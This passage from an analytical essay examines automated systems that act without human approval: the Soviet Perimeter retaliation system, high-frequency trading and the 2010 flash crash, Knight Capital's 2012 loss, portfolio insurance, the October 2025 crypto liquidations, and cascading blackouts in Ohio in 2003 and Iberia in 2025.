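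Danilevich's testimony is less clear. He first described a rocket that was launched after a massive attack and gave a signal for the automatic use of the remaining weapons. Later in the interview, he said that a fully automatic system was "very dangerous because it can cause accidental nuclear war" and that the idea had been rejected. The two statements are consistent if he was describing the command rockets first and the trigger second, but he did not explain the discrepancy.

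Hines concluded that the Soviet Union had very probably deployed the command rockets. He thought the automatic trigger had reached the design stage and possibly prototype testing, but he could not establish that it was ever fully deployed.

In his 1993 article, Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. He did not say whether the team could refuse. The article is often read as describing a machine with no people in it, partly because Blair opens by saying that thousands of warheads could be launched automatically if the top commanders were killed. His later position seems to have been firmer. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites his 2003 newspaper article for the view that Perimeter entered service with an automatic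 trigger.

Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who had helped build Perimeter, gave the duty officers a much larger role. According to Beudot, he saw them as a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might decline to fire because half the world would already be destroyed. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, was less confident, since soldiers are trained to follow checklists. When Thompson asked him what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

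The best evidence that a fully automatic system was never in service comes from Soviet documents that Podvig has studied. In the 1980s officials discussed a mode in which the reserve post would issue the order by itself once its conditions were met. They would have activated it in a period of threat and told the adversary. Podvig says that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that the command system never operated this way.

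Korobushin described the system as operational, although he had supposedly helped to stop it. He may have meant the version with duty officers and not mentioned them. He also had a reason to make retaliation sound certain, because he was explaining why American plans to attack the Soviet leadership would have been "futile". Another retired general, Iurii Kirshin, told Hines that Korobushin knew the technology well but not necessarily the strategic context, about which Danilevich was among the best informed.

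It is therefore likely that Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic version and their superiors rejected it. Surikov is the only witness who says Akhromeev made that decision.

The engineers' conduct is difficult to reconcile with Pinker's argument. Surikov's team were competent designers working on an extremely dangerous link, and the head of their institute approved the result. The restraint came from the military, and one refusal was enough because no rival organisation could build the system without the General Staff.

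### What automation adds to a threat

Once an enemy's nuclear warheads have landed, retaliating saves nobody, so an attacker may gamble that the survivors will be unwilling or unable to do it. An automatic response removes that gamble. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took this idea to its extreme in 1960 by imagining a computer that would destroy the Earth if the United States were attacked. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) explains that he was mocking the orthodox view of nuclear war as instant and unstoppable.

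The logic is easy to write down. Let G be what an attacker expects to gain from a first strike that goes unanswered, C the cost to the attacker of retaliation, and r the probability that the attacker assigns to retaliation. The attacker is deterred when

r × C > G, or equivalently r > G/C.

Automation is meant to raise the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation. If the attacker would lose twice as much from retaliation as it would gain from attacking, it is deterred only if it thinks retaliation more likely than not, so a system that raises its estimate from 40 to 90 percent prevents the attack. If it would lose twenty times as much, any estimate above 5 percent deters it, so 40 percent was already enough and the system makes no difference. Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that the second case looks more realistic.

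Soviet planners could answer that a successful decapitation would reduce C as well as r, because few missiles would be launched. But even Kalashnikov's figure of two percent leaves a terrible threat. Beudot gives the Soviet Union 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers in 1985, with at least 6,420 warheads. Assuming average loads, two percent would be 28 missiles carrying nearly 130 warheads. To order such an attack, an American president would have had to accept retaliation on that scale.

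The benefit also has to be set against the risk that the system fires by mistake. Suppose that the yearly chance of an enemy attack is a₀ without the system and a₁ with it, and that f is the yearly chance of a false triggering. If a false triggering is as bad as an attack, and the probabilities are small enough to add, the yearly risk is a₀ without the system and a₁ + f with it. Building it pays only when

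a₀ − a₁ > f.

If the system halved the yearly chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, then f would have to be below 1 in 2,000. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has published reliable ones. But Perimeter was normally switched off, which made the condition easier to meet. If the leaders activated it in one year out of twenty, the chance of a false triggering during each activation would only have to be below 1 in 100.

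Perimeter's protection against a mistaken launch depended on how independent its checks were. A false reading from the sensors and a broken line to Moscow would rarely coincide if they had separate causes, but one event could produce both. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single nuclear explosion, on the grounds that it was probably an accident. But an explosion in Moscow would have killed those leaders and silenced the lines. If the sensors required evidence of a massive attack, as Danilevich remembered, they might still have prevented a launch.

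The duty officers, Yarynich's "layer of sanity," reduced the chance of a mistake but also weakened the threat. Suppose they would fire only half the time when the checklist's conditions were met. That halves f, but it also halves the chance that Perimeter retaliates for a real attack, unless the officers can tell a real attack from a false alarm. A crew cut off in a bunker might have little information beyond the sensor readings. A fully automatic version makes the threat as strong as possible but removes any chance that someone will notice an error.

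### Did Perimeter let leaders wait?

Thompson, who interviewed Yarynich at length, defends Perimeter on different grounds. He told KPBS that it was built "to deter the Soviet Union" from acting on a false warning. Leaders who believe they have ten minutes before they are killed may launch because they mistake a flock of geese for an attack. If they know that someone will retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to see whether the warning is real. Thompson thought Perimeter had made the world safer overall.

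In the notation above, let w₀ be the yearly chance that leaders launch on a false warning without Perimeter, and w₁ the chance with it. The system then pays when

(a₀ − a₁) + (w₀ − w₁) > f.

Perimeter could satisfy this condition even if it had no effect on American decisions. But w₀ has to be large enough for the reduction to matter, and Podvig's account suggests that it was fairly small. Soviet procedure was to send the preliminary command and then wait, typically for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, before ordering a launch. Years before Perimeter was ready, planners had chosen to retaliate after an attack. The command rockets helped make that plan workable, but so did hardened silos and backup command posts.

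Korobushin gave Hines a different account. He said his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. Radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, the decision could reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and missiles could be ready in 60 seconds. He asked why else the country would have spent billions of rubles. If he was right, the danger of a launch on false warning was real and there was more for Perimeter to prevent, which supports Thompson. But Hines and colleagues also record him saying that Soviet forces were preparing only to launch before the enemy's missiles landed. This counts against Thompson, because it suggests that Soviet leaders were not content to wait.

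Podvig argues that the Soviet Union was technically able to launch on warning but did not make it the main option. In the early 1980s it began moving towards launching during an attack, but after the first explosions. Surikov said in Hines and colleagues that well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, so the basic Soviet position was to strike first in a crisis. Danilevich denied that the political leadership had ever considered a first strike. These men disagree so much about the basic plan that no one can say with confidence what Perimeter changed.

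The best-known Soviet false alarm does not support the claim that Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait. In September 1983, satellite data indicated that several missiles were coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning false. He looked for visual confirmation of the launch and did not find it. Perimeter's test was more than a year away, and Beudot dates its entry into service to 1985. No Soviet leader is on record as saying that he waited, or would have waited, because of Perimeter.

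Thompson's argument is still plausible for a severe crisis in the later 1980s, when the fear of decapitation was strong and the system was available. But to get that reassurance, leaders would have had to switch Perimeter on just when damaged communications and real explosions were most likely. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* treats a false indication of attack in Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, as one of three main routes to accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

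### A secret deterrent

The r in the first formula is the attacker's estimate, so a retaliatory system that the attacker has never heard of cannot raise it. If Perimeter was secret, then a₀ equalled a₁, and deterrence provided no benefit to offset even a small risk of false triggering. Any benefit had to come from making Soviet leaders calmer.

Thompson said that the Soviet Union had kept Perimeter secret even from its own arms negotiators, and that nobody had told George Shultz, the US secretary of state when it entered service. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) quotes the former CIA director James Woolsey's response to Thompson's description: "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." American intelligence had tracked both missiles in the 1984 test, but Blair says the test had seemed unremarkable.

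Thompson pointed out that secrecy protected Perimeter, because an enemy who knew about it would have a better chance of disabling or tricking it, which would lower the real probability of retaliation. Soviet officials were also secretive by habit. But they could have revealed that a surviving command post existed without saying where it was or how it worked. The automatic mode that Podvig found in the documents would have included a warning to the adversary, so its proponents evidently understood that secrecy weakened deterrence. Soviet leaders rejected that mode, the only version designed to be announced, and kept the system they built secret.

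Danilevich told Hines that Soviet officials had publicly promised to answer a single American nuclear weapon with everything they had. He called these statements "purely propagandistic" and said that the leaders would actually have met to discuss what to do. Officials therefore publicized an automatic response they did not intend, while concealing machinery that might have made retaliation believable.

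## Automated trading: when the slower firm loses

The Soviet General Staff could block the link in Perimeter on its own, but nobody in a financial market has that power. Many firms can connect a trading program to an exchange, and a firm that keeps a person between the program and the market may lose money to firms that don't. Trading is therefore a good test of whether a few firms can prevent a link by refusing to build it.

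### Orders and stale quotes

Most large exchanges match buyers and sellers by computer. A trader can send a limit order, which is an offer to buy or sell a set quantity at a stated price or better. If nobody will trade at that price, the order waits in a list called the order book. A market order trades immediately at the best price in the book. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the order with the best price usually trades first, and that among orders at the same price, the earliest goes first.

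A market maker is a firm that keeps limit orders to both buy and sell. It might offer to buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.02, earning the two-cent difference, or spread, whenever it does both. If news then raises the share's value to $10.10, the offer to sell at $10.02 becomes a stale quote. Other traders can snipe it, meaning they buy before the market maker cancels the offer and gain eight cents a share at the market maker's expense.

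### Why every firm buys speed

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) model N trading firms that watch a public signal of a share's value, such as the price of a related futures contract. One firm acts as market maker, and the others wait to snipe its quotes. When the signal jumps by more than half the spread, the market maker sends a cancellation and the other N − 1 firms send orders to trade against its quote. Because the firms are equally fast and the exchange handles messages one at a time, the cancellation is processed first only once in N races. With ten firms, the market maker loses nine races out of ten.

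The market maker recovers these losses from ordinary investors. Let v be the number of trades investors make per day, s the spread, j the number of jumps per day, and L the average gain from sniping after a jump. An investor pays half the spread on each trade, so the market maker earns

v × s/2 − j × L × (N − 1)/N,

while each sniper earns j × L/N. Any firm can take either role, so in equilibrium the two earn the same, which gives

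v × s/2 = j × L.

Investors therefore pay, through the spread, the full value of all the races.

Suppose ten firms compete for races worth $100 million a year, and faster equipment costs each firm $8 million a year. If none of them buys it, each earns $10 million. If only one buys it, that firm wins every race and clears $92 million, while the others earn nothing. So they all buy it, each goes back to winning one race in ten, and each keeps $2 million. Each would earn $8 million more if nobody bought the equipment, but a firm that gave it up alone would earn nothing. In the full model, new firms keep joining until no profit is left, and together the firms spend on speed everything that investors pay through the spread.

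Budish and colleagues describe a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. They also measured how long price gaps lasted between a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index. The median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed, so firms had to be ever faster to make about the same profit.

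Ordinary market data cannot show how common such races are, because it omits the losers' failed orders. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the messages themselves, including the failed ones. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, they had 2.2 billion messages from 43 days of trading on the London Stock Exchange in 2015. They found about one race per minute in each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and together they made up about 20 percent of trading volume.

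Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of wins and losses. The average race was worth about half the smallest possible price change, and the total cost to investors was about 0.005 percent of what they traded, or $5 on a $100,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this adds up to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

No person can approve an order in ten millionths of a second, so a firm that chose to put a human in the loop would lose every race it entered. It could instead give up this kind of trading, which most investors do without, but the remaining firms would go on racing. The assumption that some refusals are enough therefore fails here for an ordinary commercial reason, even if no one is foolish.

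A safer alternative exists, but only an exchange or a regulator can adopt it. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a fraction of a second and then match them all at one price, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier would gain nothing. They told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, that this would probably also make small sudden crashes less likely. They had measured the cost of the race for speed, but their claim about crashes rested on theory. The best-documented crash of this kind began when a slow institution made one large sale, and fast traders became involved later.

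### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and soon recovered most of the loss. According to Rooney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, $1 trillion in value briefly disappeared. The CFTC and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. Their staffs released the final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The following timeline comes from an edited summary reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Times are in New York time.

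Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. The E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, is among the most heavily traded ways to bet on American shares or insure against a fall in them. The buy orders waiting in its order book fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold most positions only briefly, bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs bought others while selling the equivalent shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

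Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders, who had built up about 3,300 contracts, sold some 2,000 of them, and the E-mini fell about 3 percent. The algorithm was set to sell nine percent of trading volume, so it sold faster as volume rose steeply. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives volumes of about 74,000 E-minis in the five minutes from 2:30 and 248,000 in the five minutes from 2:40. By that rule, the algorithm's sales would have risen from about 6,600 contracts to about 22,300, more than tripling while buyers were disappearing.

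Under the rule, the algorithm's own sales could also trigger more sales. If fast traders resold each of its contracts ten times within a minute, every contract would add eleven trades to the volume. Nine percent of eleven is 0.99, so the algorithm would sell almost as much again in the next minute, with no new investor involved. Nobody has shown that resale reached that level, but some certainly happened. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but increased their net holdings by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Buy orders in the book fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

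At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that this pause begins when a run of triggered orders would push the price outside a set range, which is six index points for the E-mini. Traders could still enter or cancel orders, but no orders could execute until an auction had set a new starting price. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it kept selling into the rising market until about 2:51.

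Individual shares were still in trouble. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Each firm had good reason to pause, since the prices might have come from faulty data or the exchanges might later cancel the trades. But many systems paused at about the same time. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could not keep up with a nearly tenfold increase in volume. Others left the market completely.

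Falling prices meanwhile triggered stop-loss orders, which small investors had placed to sell automatically if a share dropped below a chosen level. Some of these orders found no real buyers and traded against stub quotes, absurd prices that market makers posted only to satisfy a rule that they always quote something. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, and other trades took place at $100,000 a share.

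More than 98 percent of shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, were at prices at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled all of those trades that evening.

### The dispute over causes

According to the regulators, the selling algorithm was the trigger. The company had used a safer method before, which supports calling its use of the algorithm reckless. In an earlier sale of at least that size, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that way, compared with 20 minutes in May.

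Whether the seller could have foreseen the result is less clear. Rooney, relying on widespread press reports, identifies it as the fund manager Waddell & Reed. The firm said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading E-minis that day and had not meant to disrupt the market. It had a strong financial reason to avoid a crash, since it was selling as prices fell.

The exchange, CME Group (2010), denied that the sale was at fault, calling it legitimate hedging and pointing out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume. That comparison is misleading because much of the volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts around. Net sales by long-term investors are a better measure. From 2:32 to 2:45, these investors sold over 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000, for net sales of 30,000. The algorithm alone sold 35,000, more than that entire net amount.

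CME Group's paper of 10 May is more convincing about shares. It shows that the E-mini began to rise at 2:45:28, while Procter & Gamble kept falling until 2:47:15. The New York Stock Exchange had put Accenture into a slower trading mode at 2:46:10, and the one-cent trade took place on another venue less than two minutes later. The paper suggests that this safeguard diverted orders to other venues, which had fewer buyers and different rules. CME Group had an obvious interest in blaming another market, but the regulators' account also treats the collapse of individual shares as a separate crisis. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit."

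High-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before, according to *The Flash Crash*. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on those four days, with the account behind each one. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the algorithm was trying to sell 75,000. These findings contradict the many people who blamed the fast traders. In a June 2010 survey cited in slides for the paper, over 80 percent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash.

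This means they did nothing unusual, but the market had come to depend on firms that had no obligation to buy and could not absorb a sale that size. The study also found that when high-frequency traders bought heavily in one second of an ordinary day, prices tended to rise in the next, which is consistent with those traders sniping stale quotes.

Researchers have disagreed even about what kind of orders the algorithm sent to the exchange. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, believed the seller never used orders that would execute immediately, while the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders. If Nanex is right, the algorithm was waiting for buyers, which makes it a less likely trigger.

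In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofers place large orders that they intend to cancel, so that other traders think a price is about to move. The authorities alleged that Sarao's program had helped unbalance the order book on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. He probably made the market more fragile, but according to the authorities' timeline he had switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall.

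In response to the charges, CME Group (2015) said that it and regulators had already concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That fits poorly with the regulators' joint report, which began its explanation with a $4 billion sale of futures.

The crash fits Perrow's description of a normal accident fairly well. The sale, the fast trading, the pauses and the stop-loss orders each had a sensible purpose, and the damage came from how they interacted. The crash did little lasting harm, partly because a five-second pause gave buyers enough time to return.

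### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The system, called SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. Knight stopped using one of its functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without end if anything switched it on.

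Seven years later the New York Stock Exchange announced a new programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code to take part. Its programmers activated the new code with a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had previously activated Power Peg. They meant to delete the old Power Peg function at the same time.

A technician began copying the new code to the eight SMARS servers on 27 July and missed one, where the flag still activated Power Peg. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work, so nobody noticed.

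The first signs appeared at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff. It sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 parent orders and sent millions of child orders in response, which led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent.

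Senior staff noticed almost immediately that a huge position was building up. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alarms, and under the heavy load its figures were late and wrong. Engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg too.

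The staff had 45 minutes, several times what a president would have under launch on warning, so time was not the main problem. Disconnecting the system would have stopped the losses at any point, but Knight had never told them when to do it. Disconnecting from the market in the opening minutes is costly and embarrassing for a broker, and an engineer without clear authority may reasonably try to find the bug first.

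The case is strong evidence that competent firms sometimes build reckless links. The SEC listed the missing safeguards after the event, so hindsight may have influenced its list, but several facts predate the failure. An SEC rule in force since 2011 required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Other groups at Knight already had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group had an automatic shutdown when its losses passed a limit. In October 2011, another Knight desk accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

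The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, far less than the firm had already lost. Knight itself bore most of the damage and merged with another firm within a year. Its owners had a strong financial reason to want a second technician to check the servers, but none did. Knight installed its new code in stages, as Pinker would expect, but its reviews never considered what SMARS might do if it malfunctioned.

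### Portfolio insurance: a warning before the loss

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Much of the argument afterwards concerned portfolio insurance, a method of protecting pension funds and other large investors against a falling market. The fund used a formula to sell as prices fell and buy as they rose, usually through S&P 500 futures. People placed most of the orders, following a computer's instructions.

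For one fund in a large market, the method can work well. The trouble comes when many funds use it, because their sales lower the price and the formula then calls for more sales. Suppose that bad news lowers prices by n percent, and that each fall causes insured funds to sell enough to produce a further fall k times as large. The total fall is

n × (1 + k + k² + ...) = n/(1 − k), for k below 1.

If k is 0.2, a 4 percent fall becomes 5 percent. If k is 0.8, it becomes 20 percent. If k is 1 or more, the fall continues until other buyers step in or the insured funds have finished selling. The value of k depends on how much money follows the formula and how many buyers are ready to step in, and a single fund can't observe either. A fund that tested the method on past prices would find that it worked, because few investors were using it in those years.

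In 1983 Bruce Jacobs, then at the insurance company Prudential, warned in a memorandum that price movements would tend to snowball if many investors adopted the method. In a working paper of August 1987, two months before the crash, the economist Sanford Grossman explained why the market would be unprepared for the selling. An investor can also get protection by buying a put option, a contract that gives the right to sell at a fixed price. When many investors want these options, their price rises, which shows everyone how strong the demand for protection is. Investors who follow a formula instead do not reveal their plans to sell, so potential buyers do not set money aside.

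Options were therefore a safer alternative, but exchanges limited how many a large investor could hold. The warnings also deserve some caution, because Jacobs's memorandum became well known mainly through a book he published in 1999, and Grossman predicted greater volatility, not a crash on a particular day.

How much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash is still disputed. The presidential commission that investigated it, led by Nicholas Brady, concluded that insured funds played an important role by selling mechanically, with little regard for price. But the economist Richard Roll showed that markets around the world fell that month, many further than the American market, although portfolio insurance was mainly an American practice. A reasonable reading is that portfolio insurance made the fall in New York faster and deeper but did not start it.

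The episode matters for judging 2010, when the fund company's algorithm also sold S&P futures without regard to price and arbitrage again carried the selling into shares. The general danger of selling by formula into a market short of buyers had been public knowledge for 23 years, though nobody could have predicted one-cent trades in Accenture from the events of 1987.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

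Cryptocurrency exchanges have since automated the same kind of feedback more completely. Many let a customer with a deposit of $1,000 hold a position worth $10,000. A price fall of 10 percent would wipe out the deposit, so a program at the exchange sells the position shortly before that point, without asking the customer. This forced sale, called liquidation, lowers the price a little, which can trigger the liquidation of the next customer's position.

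On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell sharply. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions in about a day, a record, according to the data company CoinGlass. Some exchanges could not cover the losses through liquidations alone, so they began automatically closing other customers' profitable positions.

USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance used its own market's prices to value the tokens that customers had pledged as security, so its programs liquidated customers' positions in response to the fall. The company later paid compensation and changed how it calculated those prices.

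Exchanges use liquidation programs because crypto markets trade day and night, and an exchange that waited for a customer to wake up and send more money could be left with a debt that nobody would pay. But the danger was familiar by 2025, since a similar cascade had hit the market in March 2020. Lower borrowing limits would have reduced the danger, but exchanges compete for customers partly by offering high limits. An exchange that lowered its limits would risk losing business to the others, and liquidations on those exchanges would still lower the price of the coins its remaining customers held.

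## Power grids: when each part protects itself

A crypto exchange that liquidates a customer's position protects itself, but other traders bear the fall in price. Companies that own power stations, transmission lines and large transformers similarly protect their equipment with devices that disconnect it automatically when conditions could damage it. Each device is a sensible purchase, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. But when a line disconnects, its power shifts at once to other lines, and when a power station disconnects, other stations have to make up its output. Either change can push more equipment past its limits and start a cascade, in which each failure triggers the next.

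These devices are automated links in the strictest sense, because they act in a fraction of a second without human approval. The consequences can be deadly. Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out* (2012), estimated that the North American blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 deaths in New York City alone.

Grid planners usually follow a standard called N-1, which requires a grid to keep working after it loses any single line or power station. The standard gives less protection when several failures happen together. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a broken wire that put a 400-kilovolt line out of service, a typical single failure. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the grid fell unexpectedly and other lines became overloaded. Self-protection makes such combinations more likely, because similar devices with similar settings respond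 to the same disturbance.

### Frequency, voltage and relays

The current on most grids alternates direction at a frequency of 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic load shedding then cuts off blocks of customers until supply and demand balance.

Voltage, the electrical pressure, varies from place to place. It depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment in every cycle without doing any useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long transmission line does both. The reactive power that it supplies is roughly

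Q = B × V² − X × I²,

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X depend on how the line is built. A heavily loaded line has a large current, so Q becomes negative and the voltage sags. A lightly loaded line has a positive Q, so the voltage rises. Sagging voltage helped to spread the blackout of 2003, and rising voltage caused the one that hit Spain and Portugal in 2025.

A protective relay monitors a piece of equipment and trips it, or disconnects it, when the readings pass a set limit. Many lines have distance relays, which divide voltage by current. During a short circuit, voltage drops and current rises sharply, so a low ratio usually means a fault. Engineers often add a backup setting, called zone 3, that covers faults beyond the far end of the line in case the relays there fail. To detect these more distant faults, it has to trip at a higher ratio.

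An overload can lower the ratio of voltage to current on a healthy line as far as a fault would. Suppose a backup relay trips when that ratio falls below 75 ohms. A 345 kV line carrying 1,000 amperes at normal voltage gives a reading of about 199 ohms. If the current rises to 2,500 amperes and the voltage sags by 10 percent, the reading drops to about 72 ohms. The relay then disconnects a line that has no fault when the grid badly needs it.

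### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout began on the network of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces how a local problem there grew into a collapse across two countries.

At 2:14 p.m., the program that handled alarms in FirstEnergy's control room stalled. Programmers later found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes change the same data at the same time. The operators got no message about the failure, and the lack of alarms looked the same as an uneventful afternoon. When the server running the program failed at 2:41, a backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 3:08 without asking the operators whether their alarms worked.

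Power lines heat up and sag as they carry more current. At 3:05, a 345 kV line sagged into a tree while carrying only about 44 percent of its rated load. A second line hit a tree at 3:32, at 88 percent, and a third at 3:41, at 93 percent. None of them was overloaded, so all three would probably have stayed in service if FirstEnergy had kept the trees short enough. Their power moved to smaller lines, which began to trip as well. People at neighbouring utilities and power stations phoned to report trouble, but the operators had no alarms to confirm it.

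At 4:05:57, a backup relay disconnected the line between Sammis and Star, in eastern Ohio. The line had no short circuit, but high current and low voltage had pushed the relay's reading below its limit, as in the example above. Power surged onto other routes, similar relays tripped more lines in Ohio and Michigan, and power stations disconnected to protect their own machinery. In about seven minutes, the cascade shut down more than 500 generating units at 265 power stations. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Power did not return to some parts of the United States for two days.

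Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the blackout by cutting about 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped. Cutting off customers is unpleasant for operators, and FirstEnergy's operators did not know they needed to do it.

The software fault was too obscure for FirstEnergy's engineers to have reasonably predicted, but they could have set up a warning for when the alarms stopped working, whatever the cause. The company's inadequate tree-cutting is harder to excuse, because lines had also sagged into trees before the big 1996 blackouts in the western United States. The investigators found that FirstEnergy's tree-cutting followed normal industry practice, and that this practice was not good enough.

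Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) summarises the official causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power around FirstEnergy. Those causes explain how the trouble started in Ohio, but the relays do more to explain why it reached New York and Ontario. Engineers had known about this danger for 38 years, since the Northeast blackout of 1965 began when a backup relay near Niagara Falls disconnected a heavily loaded line that had no fault. Utilities could have set their relays to tolerate heavier loads, as mandatory standards later required. But the relays did protect most of the equipment, so utilities could restore power in hours or days instead of months.

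### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) introduces the panel's final report, published on 20 March 2026. The panel describes the blackout as Europe's worst in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

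It was a sunny spring day, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Its solar and wind farms ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they produced, regardless of the voltage. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, gives the range of power factors as 0.98 to 1. At 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 megavars of reactive power per megawatt. If it cuts its output by 500 MW, it absorbs about 100 megavars less, and the voltage nearby rises. A plant that controlled its voltage would respond to the rise by absorbing more reactive power.

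The panel's timeline, as Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* recounts it, begins with two oscillations, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, and the direct-current link to France switched to a mode that kept its power flow constant. These measures calmed the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

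Just after 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and small solar and wind units also began to drop out. Voltages rose quickly. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for journalists, describes the disconnections that followed.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Transformer serving wind and solar plants near Granada trips | 355 MW |
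| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
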